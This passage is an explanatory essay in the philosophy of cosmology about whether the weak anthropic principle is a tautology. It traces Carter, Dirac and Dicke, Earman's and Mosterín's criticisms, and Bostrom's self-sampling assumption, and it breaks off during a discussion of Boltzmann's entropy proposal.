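# Is the weak anthropic principle a tautology? The objection and Nick Bostrom's reply

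## The weak anthropic principle and the argument it was made for

According to the weak anthropic principle in cosmology, the conditions that observers need to exist limit what those observers can see. Critics object that this is a tautology, a statement that is true whatever the world is like. They argue that a tautology rules nothing out, so it cannot explain or predict anything.

The principle goes back to a talk that Brandon Carter, an Australian-born physicist then at Cambridge, gave in Kraków in September 1973, at a meeting for the 500th anniversary of Copernicus's birth. According to the historian of science Helge Kragh (2010), in *The Road to the Anthropic Principle*, Carter thought the point so obvious that he needed a reason to write it down. His reason was that colleagues had taken the wrong lesson from Copernicus. It is sound not to assume, without evidence, that we are at the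 centre of the universe, but some cosmologists had gone further and concluded that our position is not special in any way. Carter thought that plainly false. We need particular temperatures and a particular chemistry, which are not found everywhere in the universe or at all times.

### Carter's wording

Carter (1974), in *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, first stated the idea in general terms: the "conditions necessary for our presence as observers" must limit what we can expect to observe. He then distinguished two versions. According to the weak anthropic principle (WAP), our location in the universe is "necessarily privileged", at least to the extent that it must be "compatible with our existence as observers", and we must "be prepared to take account" of this. Location includes time as well as place, and only time matters in Carter's main example. The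 strong anthropic principle (SAP) is that the universe, including its physical constants and other basic parameters, "must be such as to admit the creation of observers within it" at some point.

The two principles differ in scope, since WAP is about where and when observers find themselves inside a universe that can support them, and SAP is about what the universe as a whole has to be like. In *Anthropic Principles*, the third chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) describes a reading due to John Leslie on which scope is the only difference. On that reading, SAP places observers within a collection of universes just as WAP places them within one, and the line between the principles is blurry because nobody has a sharp definition of "a universe". Carter, however, thought that a prediction from WAP could amount to a complete physical explanation, while a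 prediction from SAP explains something only if many universes exist with different constants, which he regarded as a last resort.

Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, regretted that the word "anthropic" suggests the principle applies only to mankind. Any extraterrestrial civilisation could use the principle just as well, so he offered "self-selection principle" as a better name. Bostrom goes further and says that an observer in the relevant sense need not be alive, if being alive means having a metabolism and reproducing.

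### Observation selection effects

Carter meant the principle as a warning about an ordinary mistake in weighing evidence. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, by Bostrom, opens with the standard illustration. You catch a hundred fish from a pond, all of them longer than six inches. If your net took fish of every size at random, this would be strong evidence that the pond holds no small fish. But if anything under six inches slips through the holes in your net, the catch would look the same whether the pond was full of minnows or had none, so it cannot help you decide.

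The general name for this is a selection effect: the way people gather the evidence determines in part what evidence they get. The reviewer of *Anthropic Bias* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of the magazine *Literary Digest*, whose method of polling before the 1936 US presidential election had a bias against Roosevelt's supporters. In an observation selection effect, the observer's own existence plays the part of the net. Nobody can take a measurement at a place or time where nobody can live. (People can take measurements *about* such places and times, since telescopes pick up light from long before there was life, and the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush (2003), in *Copernicus, Kant, and the anthropic cosmological principles*, faults Carter's wording on this ground.)

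### Dirac's coincidence

The case that first drew Carter's attention came from Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics. In *The Cosmological Constants*, a short letter to *Nature*, Dirac (1937) started from the weakness of gravity. The electric force between an electron and a proton is about 10^39 times stronger than the gravitational force between them. This ratio is the same in any units, and Dirac doubted that theorists would ever derive a number of that size in the usual way.

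Dirac then expressed the age of the universe, which astronomers at the time put at about two billion years, in an atomic unit of time, roughly the time light takes to pass an electron. The answer was again about 10^39. The choice of unit is partly arbitrary, but the following year, in *A new basis for cosmology*, he listed six simple candidates and pointed out that switching among them would change the result by a few powers of ten at most, which he thought harmless for numbers with forty digits.

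Dirac did not believe that two such numbers could agree by accident. In ordinary physics, the ratio of the forces stays constant as the universe ages, so the numbers would agree now but not in the distant past or future. Dirac proposed instead that the agreement is permanent. If the ratio grows in step with the age of the universe, gravity must be getting weaker in inverse proportion to time. When the universe reaches an age of 10^50 atomic units, the electric force would be about 10^50 times stronger than gravity.

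Most physicists did not respond to this. According to Roush, the theory seemed to them to rest on numerology, and many would have seen no need to explain the match.

### Dicke's reply

Robert Dicke, a physicist at Princeton, answered Dirac, first in passing in 1957 and then in *Nature* in 1961. He argued that the match at the present time is evidence of a permanent law only if the present is in effect a random draw from the whole history of the universe, and he denied that it is.

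Robert Dicke wrote that "carbon is required to make physicists". Stars make carbon and the other heavy elements and scatter them when they die, so there could be no physicists until some stars had burned out. Physicists also need warmth from stars that are still burning, and much later only a few feeble stars will remain. Anyone who measures the age of the universe will therefore find that it is about the lifetime of a star.

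So far this has nothing to do with 10^39. The connection is that the weakness of gravity also fixes how long stars live. A star's lifetime is the energy it can release divided by the rate at which it gives energy off, and Carter's 1974 paper contains a rough estimate of both from the constants of physics. Weaker gravity makes for stars that contain more matter and last longer. The lifetime comes out, very roughly, as an atomic unit of time multiplied by the inverse of the gravitational coupling. The coupling is a dimensionless measure of the gravitational pull between two protons, Gm²/ħc, where G is Newton's constant, m the proton's mass, ħ Planck's constant divided by 2π, and c the speed of light. Its inverse is about 1.7 × 10^38, which Kragh rounds to 2 × 10^38. For the unit of time one can take ħ/mc², this time with the electron's mass, which is about 1.3 × 10^−21 seconds. Then:

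(1.7 × 10^38) × (1.3 × 10^−21 s) ≈ 2 × 10^17 s ≈ 7 billion years

This product gives the order of magnitude of both a star's lifetime and the age of the universe. The philosopher John Earman (1987), in *The Sap Also Rises*, writes Dirac's coincidence as an equation that can be rearranged to set the age of the universe equal to this product. Dirac's figure of two billion years is within a factor of four of the product. Later estimates of the age are several times higher than Dirac's, but the difference doesn't matter at this level of precision.

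The estimate is also imprecise. If one uses the proton's mass in the unit of time as well, as Dicke did in 1961, the answer drops by a factor of about 1,800, to about four million years. But Dirac had accepted errors of a few powers of ten, so Dicke could fairly do the same.

Physicists therefore exist only at a stage of cosmic history when the match holds. Anyone able to look for it will find it, even if gravity has never changed.

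Carter argued in 1983 that observers elsewhere who could do without carbon or starlight are irrelevant to Dicke's argument, even if they outnumber us. Dicke's limits may apply only to creatures like us, but we know that we belong to a form of life that depends on a star and a planet, and any estimate of what we were likely to measure has to include that knowledge.

According to Roush, Dicke's argument removed the only evidence Dirac had, the coincidence, and so left no empirical reason to adopt his theory. The theory could still be true, just as finding large holes in a net does not show that the pond contains minnows. Dicke himself did not object to the idea of varying gravity. In the same year, he and Carl Brans published a theory in which the gravitational constant can change over space and time.

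Refuting Dirac would take evidence about the strength of gravity at some other time. Edward Teller had tried the right kind of test. He calculated that if gravity had been weakening as Dirac proposed, the Earth would have been at 110 °C in the Cambrian period, when life already existed. Physicists later came to doubt his assumptions.

In a brief reply, which Kragh quotes, Dirac said he saw no decisive argument for either side. He preferred his own theory because it allowed habitable planets to exist forever, which is much weaker support than the coincidence had seemed to offer.

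It is less clear whether Dicke *explained* the coincidence. Carter cited Dicke's argument as his model of a complete explanation from WAP, but Roush thinks this too generous. She thinks Dicke explained why anyone who used Dirac's method would get Dirac's result, but not why gravity is as weak as it is. Kragh likewise notes that Dicke never claimed to have explained the age of the universe. Roush's narrower description seems right, and it is enough for Dicke's purpose, which was to block an inference.

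### The same argument in probabilities

Carter's 1983 paper puts the reasoning in terms of probability, and most of the later debate follows suit. Three terms are needed. The prior of a theory is how probable one takes it to be before the evidence comes in. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the theory were true. The posterior is how probable one should take the theory to be once the evidence is in. Bayes' theorem connects them:

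P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E)

Here T is the theory, E is the evidence, and the upright bar means "given". P(T) is the prior, P(E | T) the likelihood and P(T | E) the posterior. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, averaged over all the theories in play according to their priors. To compare two theories A and B, one divides the equation for A by the equation for B, and P(E) drops out:

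P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The evidence shifts the odds between A and B only if it is more likely under one than under the other. The result therefore depends heavily on how one sets these likelihoods. Bostrom wants to replace WAP with the self-sampling assumption, which is a rule for setting them.

Carter's first illustration is a barn that is losing wheat. Theory A is that mice are taking it, theory B is that rats are, and the two seem equally plausible. You set a trap, and the first animal in it is a mouse. Suppose the chance of this was 90% if mice are the culprits and 10% if rats are. The odds then move from even to nine to one in favour of mice. But suppose you then notice that the trap is an ordinary mousetrap, too small for a rat. Unless mice are very rare, the first animal in it was going to be a mouse on either theory, so both likelihoods are close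 to 1 and the odds stay even.

Dirac's case works the same way. Let A be his theory and B the orthodox one, on which gravity is constant. If A is true, the match holds at all times. If B is true, it holds during only one stage of cosmic history, and a moment drawn at random would very probably fall outside that stage, so the coincidence would favour Dirac enormously. But no physicist could have taken the measurement at a random moment. Given that the measurement requires physicists who depend on stars, the match is nearly certain on B as well, so the ratio of likelihoods falls to about 1 and the prior odds do not change. Earman reaches the same result by a slightly different calculation.

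Carter also applied the reasoning to life on other planets. The Earth was the only obviously habitable planet anyone had been able to examine, and it has life, so people inferred that life is common on planets of that kind. But the first such planet that any observers examine will be their own, and it will have life whether life is common or extremely rare. Finding life on a second habitable planet, chosen at random, would be real evidence that life is common.

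## The charge of emptiness and whether the principle is a tautology

Physicists and philosophers almost all accept Dicke's argument against Dirac. They disagree about whether WAP contributes anything to it. The objection that it does not can be put in three lines:

1. WAP is a tautology.
2. A tautology cannot explain or predict anything.
3. So WAP cannot explain or predict anything.

Critics rarely spell out the objection like this, and some of the best-known verdicts are only a phrase long. The physicist Heinz Pagels, in a 1985 article that Earman quotes, called the anthropic principle "an unscientific idea" and wondered how something so sterile could spread so widely. The philosopher Ernan McMullin, in *Indifference principle and anthropic principle in cosmology* (1993), called the weak version "virtually trivial".

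These verdicts conflate three complaints. The first is that WAP is true whatever the world is like. The second is that WAP does not explain why anything in the universe is as it is. The third is that ordinary rules for weighing evidence already contain WAP, so it does not need its own name.

A principle can be open to one of these complaints and not the others. A report that the barometer has fallen does not explain the storm, but it is not a tautology. The advice to check that your thermometer works is redundant, since it follows from general rules about evidence, but it is still good advice. Only the complaint about logic supports premise 1. Showing that a principle is redundant does not show that it is empty, because whatever follows from a sound rule is also sound.

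### Earman's calculation

People often cite Earman for the complaint about logic, because he wrote that in the published wordings of WAP it is "hard to find anything stronger than a tautology". But he then asked how, if so, Carter could have hoped to get an explanation from it. He answered that Dicke and Carter had used WAP as a special case of a familiar rule for judging how evidence bears on a theory, not as a claim about the world. That is the complaint about redundancy. It put him at odds with the enthusiasts, because he thought anthropic reasoning was no new method of explanation, and with Pagels, because he did not think it unscientific.

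He supports this with a calculation. As before, A is Dirac's theory and B the orthodox one, here the standard big bang theory. Let C be the evidence that Dirac's coincidence holds now, and L the fact that life such as ours now exists. One way to remove Dirac's apparent advantage is to add a special rule for selection effects: work out every likelihood on the assumption L. Earman describes this device and then drops it as unnecessary. Standard Bayesian reasoning already requires people to use their total evidence, and L is part of that evidence. With K for everything else we know, the rules of probability give, for any theory T:

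P(C & L & K | T) = P(C | L & K & T) × P(L | K & T) × P(K | T)

The first factor on the right is the probability of the coincidence given that life exists, which is close to 1 for both theories. Earman assumes that the last factor is about the same for both. If the priors are also equal, then in the ratio of the posteriors everything cancels except the middle factor:

P(A | C & L & K) / P(B | C & L & K) ≈ P(L | K & A) / P(L | K & B)

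So the odds stay even unless one theory makes life more probable than the other. Nothing in the calculation is specific to cosmology or observers, and Earman concludes that WAP is "nothing but a corollary of a truism of confirmation theory", the study of when evidence supports a hypothesis.

The leftover ratio matters, and he thinks that anthropic arguments tend to neglect it. His example is the steady-state theory of Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle, on which the universe has no beginning and new matter forms continually as it expands. Astronomers can calculate a time scale from the rate of expansion, and it is about as long as the life of a typical star. On the big bang theory Dicke's argument accounts for this match. On the steady-state theory stars could just as well live for a much shorter or a much longer time, so the match seems to count against it. But one would expect a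 steady-state universe to contain many places fit for life, and one would not expect this of a typical big bang universe. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the match has a 1% chance on the steady-state theory and is nearly certain on the big bang theory, while life is a hundred times more probable on the steady-state theory. The two effects then cancel exactly. (The physicist Frank Tipler turned the abundance of life into an objection: in a steady-state universe, he argued, aliens should have overrun us by now.)

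The special rule for selection effects can hide this. Anyone who assumes L when working out the likelihoods, but keeps the priors they had before considering L, ignores whatever the existence of life shows about the theories, whereas the full calculation includes it.

According to Earman, the non-trivial part of the method is the physics. To show that P(C | L & K & B) is close to 1, Dicke had to know where carbon comes from and how gravity determines the lifetimes of stars. Life itself is barely relevant, since stars and planets with a carbon chemistry but no organisms would do just as well. Earman suspects that some brilliant physicists wanted a grand principle to make their clever arguments profound.

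The objection that WAP is redundant holds up well for Dicke's argument, but it is a limited criticism. Dirac knew he was alive, but it did not occur to him that this had any bearing on the coincidence he had noticed. The rule that one should use all one's evidence doesn't specify which part will matter, and WAP at least points to a part that people overlook.

### Harry's crash

Earman allows that Dicke explained away the surprise one might feel at Dirac's coincidence, but he tells a story to show why not every feature of the universe that life needs can be treated in the same way. Harry's car skids on a wet road, jumps the guard rail and plunges towards rocks 100 feet below. Harry wakes up between clean sheets and is amazed to find that he has no broken bones.

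In one sense, a man who survives driving off a cliff should not be surprised to find his body more or less whole, because if the crash had mangled it he could not be looking at it. But he has good reason to be surprised that his body *is* whole. People who drive off cliffs seldom survive, and the fact that only survivors can inspect themselves does not improve their chances.

The same ambiguity affects fine-tuning, the apparent fact that small changes in some physical constants would have made life impossible. A physicist who finds this amazing will not be satisfied by a proof that life requires the constants to lie in a narrow range, because that proof is what caused the amazement. (Earman is not sure that amazement is the right response. He imagines mud worms marvelling that they could not survive if mud conducted heat slightly differently.)

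Dicke's case differs from Harry's because the big bang theory itself implies that there are other times, when the match fails and no physicists exist, so selection can operate over a range of times. The constants have a comparable range only if there are other universes, or other regions of this one, where they differ. Earman thinks that anthropic explanations of the constants need independent reasons to believe such places exist, and in 1987 he found the available reasons weak.

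### Mosterín's stronger claim

The Spanish philosopher of science Jesús Mosterín went further than Earman. In *Anthropic Explanations in Cosmology* (2004), he calls WAP "a mere tautology" in both its direct and its Bayesian form, and argues that it is a pattern of inference, not of explanation. He had already made the argument at length in Spanish, in *Examen del principio antrópico en cosmología* (2002).

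Mosterín argues that WAP, in its direct form, is an application of *modus ponens*, the rule that lets one infer B from "if A, then B" together with A. If human beings exist, the constants of physics must lie within certain limits. Human beings exist, so the constants lie within those limits. The existence of cockroaches or stones would serve equally well as the premise. The Stoics already knew the rule, and in his view we learn from this use of it only that the constants have values we have already measured.

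For the Bayesian form, let R be the hypothesis that the constants and parameters lie in the range that permits carbon-based life, L the fact that there is such life on Earth, and M the standard cosmological model. Then:

If P(L | R & M) > P(L | M), then P(R | L & M) > P(R | M)

Life is more probable if the constants permit it, so the existence of life raises the probability that they do. Mosterín accepts that this is formally correct, but he finds it odd to treat all of modern cosmology as background knowledge and the existence of life as new evidence, and he still considers the result sterile. If R is strictly necessary for life, P(R | L & M) is exactly 1, and the Bayesian form is just *modus ponens* in different notation.

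But the Bayesian argument that Carter and Earman discuss is different. They compare two rival theories, ask whether a coincidence favours one of them, and conclude that it does not. Not everyone already knew this, since Dirac had built a cosmology on the opposite assumption. Mosterín himself accepts Dicke's account of the coincidence and agrees that it removes the need for varying gravity. He objects there that the range of ages compatible with carbon and planets is very wide, from a few million years to hundreds of billions.

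His argument about explanation is stronger. If I open my umbrella because it is raining, you can infer the rain from the open umbrella, but the umbrella does not explain the rain. Likewise, the existence of mammals shows that the atmosphere contains oxygen but does not explain why, since the oxygen was there long before the mammals. Causes explain their effects, and our existence cannot have caused the early state of the universe. This counts against Carter's claim that WAP can supply a complete physical explanation, but not against Dicke's use of anthropic reasoning to block an inference.

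Mosterín also denies that WAP has ever predicted anything new. Barrow and Tipler had offered an example of such a prediction in their 1986 book *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*. In 1953 Hoyle was trying to understand how stars make carbon. Two helium nuclei can join to form beryllium, but the beryllium breaks up almost at once, usually before a third helium nucleus can hit it. Hoyle worked out that stars could produce enough carbon only if the carbon nucleus had an excited state at a particular energy, about 7.6 million electronvolts above its ground state. Experimenters looked for the state and, to their surprise, found it.

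Mosterín replies that Hoyle's premise was the abundance of carbon, and that Hoyle's paper does not mention life or observers. That seems right, and it means the example is not a success for a principle about observers. But the example also weakens Mosterín's charge of sterility, because Hoyle's inference had the same form that Mosterín finds in WAP. Hoyle reasoned that there could not be this much carbon without the excited state, and that there is this much carbon, so the state exists. The conclusion was new because the physics in the first premise was new. An inference of this form can therefore yield a prediction, even though the logical rule behind it is trivial.

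### Which wordings are tautologies

Whether premise 1 is true depends on how the principle is worded. It is plainly true of John Leslie's version, which says that intelligent beings can find themselves only where intelligent life is possible. Bostrom accepts in *Anthropic Principles* that this is a tautology, and Leslie intended it as one. Premise 1 is equally true of Roush's "Trivial Anthropic Principle", which says that since human beings exist, they must be possible.

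Carter's own WAP is harder to classify because it combines a statement with an instruction. The statement, that our location is compatible with our existence, could hardly be false. Mosterín points out that everything has this "privilege", including the bacteria that live without oxygen in the guts of termites. The instruction is that we must *be prepared to take account* of this fact. An instruction is neither true nor false, so it cannot be a tautology. But this one is vague because, as Bostrom complains, Carter's definition does not specify how to take account of the fact.

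Carter's more general statement is that the conditions for our presence must restrict what we can expect to observe. If Roush's point about telescopes is right, this statement is false, and so not a tautology. She adds that Dicke's argument worked only because Dirac had relied on a measurement of the present epoch. Dirac's reply to Dicke proposed a way to test the relation at other times. Roush also doubts that anyone can set limits on what we can *expect* to observe, because people have been so bad at predicting what their descendants would observe.

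She corrects "must" to "may": the conditions necessary for our presence as observers may restrict what we observe. We would then look for the bias in each case, and better methods might remove it.

A defender of Carter could answer that "observe" refers to where the observer is, not what the observer sees. The light from a distant galaxy is billions of years old, but it reaches a telescope here and now. That reading makes the statement true again, but also closer to trivial. Roush's version avoids both problems. It is not a logical truth, because if observers could live anywhere and at any time, their needs would not bias their evidence. But it is a weak claim, and becomes useful only when someone identifies a particular bias, as Dicke did.

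Bostrom shows that Barrow and Tipler's version of the weak anthropic principle is not a tautology, although they call it one. Their version says that the values we observe for physical quantities are restricted by the requirement that carbon-based life can evolve somewhere and has had time to do so. It would not be contradictory for some observers to be made of other elements, or even for us to discover that we are. The restriction to carbon therefore gives the principle content, but Bostrom regards it as a mistake because Carter meant the principle to apply to any observer.

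The philosopher Joseph Życiński starts from a similar wording, in which the observed parameters belong to the small set of values that carbon-based life requires. In *The Non-Trivial Character of the Weak Anthropic Principle* (1992), he argues that things are trivial only relative to a body of knowledge. It is obvious to us that the Morning Star is the Evening Star, but it wasn't to the astronomers of ancient Babylonia. The dark night sky seemed unremarkable until the nineteenth century, when Heinrich Olbers pointed out that a sky full of evenly distributed stars should be bright. Życiński thinks WAP would become physically trivial only if cosmologists found a law that forced the parameters to take life-permitting values.

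These examples show that a fact that looks obvious can be a discovery, but they do not answer the complaint that the principle is a tautology. Astronomers had to discover that the Morning Star is the Evening Star because logic alone could not establish it, whereas a tautology is true whatever anyone discovers. The surprising part of Życiński's wording is that the life-permitting set is *small*, which is the fine-tuning claim and has to be established by physicists' calculations.

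A more recent proposal removes observers from the condition. Azhar and Linnemann (2025), in *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle*, point out that physical theories contain no definition of an observer, and that the conditions for a particular observer include much that is irrelevant to cosmology. If the observer is Joe, a 24-year-old from Cambridge, one of the conditions is that his parents met. They propose replacing "our presence as observers" with a physical state that a theory can describe and from which observers might arise, such as small variations in the density of the early universe. Whether and how tightly that state restricts the value of some quantity is then a question for physics. Azhar and Linnemann claim no more for the result than Earman did for Dicke's argument, which is that it serves as a warning about selection effects and can explain away surprise at a value without explaining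 the value.

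## Bostrom's reply: from a truism to a rule for weighing evidence

Bostrom agrees with much of the criticism. He accepts that Leslie's version of the principle is a tautology, and he grants in *Anthropic Principles* that Carter's wording of WAP can be read as one. The problem with SAP is the word "must". If the universe "must" admit observers only in the sense that our existence shows that it does, SAP is true, but it is hard to see how it could be useful. If "must" means a metaphysical or theological necessity, SAP makes a substantial claim, but that claim needs justification.

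So Bostrom leaves premise 1 unchallenged for the versions critics usually have in mind, but disputes premise 2, that a tautology cannot explain or predict anything. He then argues that the tautological versions are still too weak for what cosmologists need, and replaces them with a different kind of principle.

### Lions in the wood

Leslie attacks premise 2 with an example. Three groups of four lions enter a wood and only eleven lions come out, so going in would be risky. Explaining the risk requires the fact that three fours make twelve. This fact is true whatever the world is like and contains no information about lions, but without it we could not conclude from the counts that a lion is still in the wood.

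Premise 2 is therefore true only of a tautology used on its own. Bostrom distinguishes truth from applicability. Nobody doubts that Leslie's principles are true, but whether they can play a part in an interesting explanation depends on what the world is like, and that is an open question.

Leslie's "Superweak Anthropic Principle" is that if intelligent life always depends on very improbable events, then any intelligent beings evolved where those events happened. Michael Hart's most optimistic estimate of the chance that the right molecules would collide and form a short self-replicating string of DNA was 1 in 10^3,000, though Bostrom adds that some unknown chemical process might make it much easier for life to start. The principle is true however many Earth-like planets there are. But if there were only a few, odds like Hart's would leave our existence a mystery, and the principle would not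 help explain it. If there are infinitely many, life will almost certainly arise somewhere, and it is no surprise that we find ourselves on a planet where it did.

The same is true of fine-tuning. Leslie's SAP, that observers find themselves only in universes where observers can exist, would be true even if ours were the only universe, but it could not then help to explain why the constants permit life. According to Bostrom (2005), an explanation also requires that other universes actually exist, not just that they are possible, and that they differ widely enough in the relevant constants. Most observers must live in the universes with life-permitting values, and the collection of universes must not itself need fine-tuning, because that would only postpone the question.

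Bostrom argues in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, the second chapter of his book, that adding universes makes it more likely that some universe has a given feature, but less likely that we are in any particular universe that has it. A larger collection can therefore make us more likely to see the feature if observers can live only where it is present, but generally not if they could live anywhere.

Whether such a collection exists is a question for physics, and physicists disagree. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026), an open online poll of 1,675 people, found that 19.9% attributed the values of the constants to anthropic selection in a multiverse, 26.0% considered them brute facts, 15.7% thought a principle sets them, and 8.9% chose an intelligent designer.

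The lion example refutes premise 2, but it gives WAP no more standing than a line of the multiplication table, which is roughly the standing it had after Earman's charge of redundancy. If Bostrom had stopped here, the critics could have accepted everything he said and still wondered why anyone needed a principle.

### Why the truism is too weak

Bostrom's 2005 paper gives an example of what the tautological versions leave out. Suppose that, according to some theory, there are 100 universes. Ninety are lifeless, nine contain a million observers each, and one contains a billion. SAP implies that we should not expect to observe a lifeless universe, even though most are lifeless. But it doesn't determine which of the other ten we should expect to observe. The most populated universe contains a billion of the 1,009 million observers, or just over 99%, so it seems that, given the theory, we should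 expect to be there. A principle about where observers *can* be cannot account for this.

His main argument is about very large universes. Black holes slowly evaporate, giving off radiation at random, and there is a tiny but non-zero probability that a given black hole will emit a boot, a computer, or a human brain in any particular state. If mental states depend only on brain states, such a brain could have the experience of reading a number off an instrument. Some of these freak observers would be deluded, though others would be right because an instrument had appeared along with the brain. If there are infinitely many black holes, it is certain, or at least has probability 1, that every possible human observation occurs somewhere. The argument doesn't depend on black holes, since molecules in a gas cloud could also come together by chance to form a brain.

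Bostrom calls a world a Big World if it is so large and random that it is highly probable that every possible human observation is made by someone. In 2002 he thought we probably live in one. On the standard big bang theory, space is infinite if it has the simplest topology and is open or flat. Most multiverse theories also imply an infinite world.

The trouble is that observation then seems unable to tell one Big World theory from another. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, derives this from Bayes' theorem. Let W be the assumption that we live in a Big World, T a theory compatible with it, and E the evidence that someone, somewhere, makes a certain observation. Then:

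P(T | E & W) = P(E | T & W) × P(T | W) / P(E | W)

In a Big World somebody makes the observation whether or not T is true. So P(E | T & W) and P(E | W) are both about 1, and the equation reduces to:

P(T | E & W) ≈ P(T | W)

The evidence leaves T exactly as probable as it was before.

Bostrom's example is the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the hot early universe. Its measured temperature is about 2.7 K (2.7 degrees above absolute zero). Let T1 be the theory that this is the true temperature, and T2 a theory that the true temperature is 3.1 K. If T2 is true and the world is big, some observers will still see 2.7 K, because they are deluded or live where a random fluctuation has changed the temperature. "Someone observes 2.7 K" is therefore practically certain on both theories, so it gives us no reason to prefer T1.

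This is more radical than the familiar point that one can always rescue a theory from awkward evidence by changing some other assumption. On that view, the data could still make T2 very improbable while remaining logically compatible with it, but here they do not. Nothing in the derivation restricts T to cosmology, so in a Big World no observation would bear on any scientific question. Bostrom adds in a footnote that Big World theories would undermine themselves, since the evidence for them also consists of observations.

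He considers the conclusion absurd and looks for the mistake. Simply assuming that our observations are accurate does not avoid the conclusion, because random processes can produce small environments as well as brains, so T2 also implies that some observers correctly measure 2.7 K in an unusual patch of space. The assumption might save some tests that involve galactic superclusters, which may be too large to form in this way, but not ordinary measurements. It also doesn't help us decide when to stop trusting our senses. A patient in a detox unit who feels bugs crawling under the skin, and knows that nearly everyone in that situation is hallucinating, should not assume that the bugs are real.

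WAP and SAP do not help either, because they exclude only places without observers, and a Big World has freak observers nearly everywhere, including in universes whose constants rule out ordinary life. A fluctuation at 2.7 K in a universe at 3.1 K is a location "compatible with our existence as observers", so Carter's principle does not count against our being in one. This also weakens the first part of Bostrom's reply. The explanation of fine-tuning assumed that observers could not find themselves in an untuned universe. In a large enough multiverse some of them do, so Leslie's SAP is still true but no longer rules out our being in such a universe.

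The argument depends on our living in a Big World, so someone who thinks the universe is small can ignore the threat to actual science. But a method for weighing evidence should still work if the universe is large.

### The self-sampling assumption

The obvious response is that for each freak observer there are trillions upon trillions of ordinary ones, who evolved on planets and whose instruments work. We might be freaks, but this is so unlikely that we can ignore the possibility. Bostrom agrees, but thinks the response needs two changes to become an argument.

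Bostrom first replaces the evidence E, that someone observes 2.7 K, with E*, that *we* observe 2.7 K. E* is indexical evidence, meaning that it is partly about who we are. We know E*, and it implies E but not the other way round, so Earman's own rule that one should use all one's evidence already requires us to use E*.

But that rule does not tell us how probable E* is on a given theory. A cosmological theory may imply that a certain fraction of observers see 2.7 K, but it does not specify which observers we are. The second change, which Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption (SSA), is a rule for assigning the probability of E*. Under this rule, people reason "as if" each of them were a random draw from their reference class, the set of observers they count themselves among. The probability of E* on a theory is then the fraction of that class who would observe what we do if the theory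 were true.

He illustrates the rule with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates three people in separate rooms. If it lands heads, two of them have black beards and one has a white beard. If it lands tails, one has a black beard and two have white ones. You know all this, you look in the mirror, and your beard is black. "Someone has a black beard" was certain either way, so it tells you nothing about the coin. "I have a black beard" has a probability of 2/3 on heads and 1/3 on tails, according to SSA, and therefore:

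P(heads | my beard is black) = (2/3 × 1/2) / (2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

The temperature case differs only in its numbers, which the following invented ones can illustrate. Suppose that every observer takes the measurement, that 99.9% of them see 2.7 K if T1 is true, and that one in a billion does if T2 is true. Then:

P(E* | T1 & W) / P(E* | T2 & W) = 0.999 / 0.000000001 ≈ 1 billion

If the two theories were equally probable beforehand, the odds are now about a billion to one in favour of T1. Even someone who had favoured T2 by a million to one would now favour T1 by about a thousand to one. The freak observers still exist, but they have almost no effect on the result.

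Bostrom proposes that scientists adopt SSA "or something like it". The qualification matters because the example shows that they need some way to get from fractions of observers to probabilities, but not that SSA is the only way. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), the statistician Radford Neal accepts that freak observers "might appear to force acceptance of SSA" but offers a rival rule.

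Bostrom also openly assumes in his calculation that the number of observers is finite. This is awkward because an infinite universe made the problem pressing in the first place, and there "the fraction of observers" has no straightforward meaning. He suggests using densities instead, by calculating the fraction within a limited region and letting the region grow. This works if the universe is much the same everywhere, but it can fail. In one of his examples, an observer sees one thing for a day, another for two days, the first again for four days, the second for eight, and so on forever. The running share of days spent on the first never settles, but keeps swinging between about a third and two thirds.

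### Gott's version

The astrophysicist Richard Gott had already added randomness to the principle in 1993. According to his "Copernican anthropic principle", your location is "picked at random" from those of all the intelligent observers who ever exist, and you could have been any of them. Bostrom thinks this is closer to correct than any earlier version, because it can deal with Big Worlds.

Bostrom has two small complaints. First, "picked at random" suggests that something did the picking. Second, it is far from clear that you *could* have been somebody else. He admits that a charitable reading could avoid both problems. He makes a more serious objection to Gott's approach in his chapter on the Doomsday argument, an argument that the human species is likely to die out sooner than we think.

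SSA avoids the two small problems through the words "as if". Its probabilities describe what we should believe when we don't know which observers we are, so they don't require a physical lottery. The 2005 paper illustrates this with a dungeon of 100 cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell. If all the prisoners bet on blue, ninety will win. This holds whether the jailer drew lots or the prisoners have been in their cells since the beginning of the universe, as long as they have no clue about the colour.

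### How the truism follows from the rule

WAP and SAP, in Carter's and Leslie's sense, are special cases of SSA. Suppose that on some theory there is one universe, and part of it has no observers. A randomly chosen observer has no chance of being in that part, so under SSA the theory gives zero probability to our being there, which is the claim WAP makes. (Bostrom specifies that we cannot observe such a region "from the inside", since we might still see it through a telescope.) The same reasoning applied to whole universes gives SAP. SSA also applies when the fraction of observers is greater than zero, which the tautological principles do not cover.

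SSA itself is not a tautology. A prisoner in the dungeon who is only 50% confident of being in a blue cell seems to be reasoning badly, but he has not contradicted himself. Bostrom calls SSA a methodological prescription, a rule about how confident reasonable people should be in certain situations. He does not insist that rationality strictly requires it. It is enough for him that many intelligent people, on reflection, find that they already reason this way. In the 2005 paper he says that anthropic principles make no specific empirical assertions. So he concedes to the critics that the principle by itself gives no information about the world, but denies that this makes it useless. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks he was right to give up the label "anthropic principle", though Bostrom still presents SSA as a way of spelling out what Carter meant.

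The clearest sign that the rule goes beyond the truism is a theory that satisfies the truism but fails the rule. *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, chapter 5 of the book, discusses such a theory, which the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann proposed in 1895. Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, is low but increasing in the part of the universe we can see. Boltzmann suggested that the universe as a whole has high entropy, but that a large enough universe will have low entropy in a few places by chance. Life can exist only in those places, so naturally we live in one.

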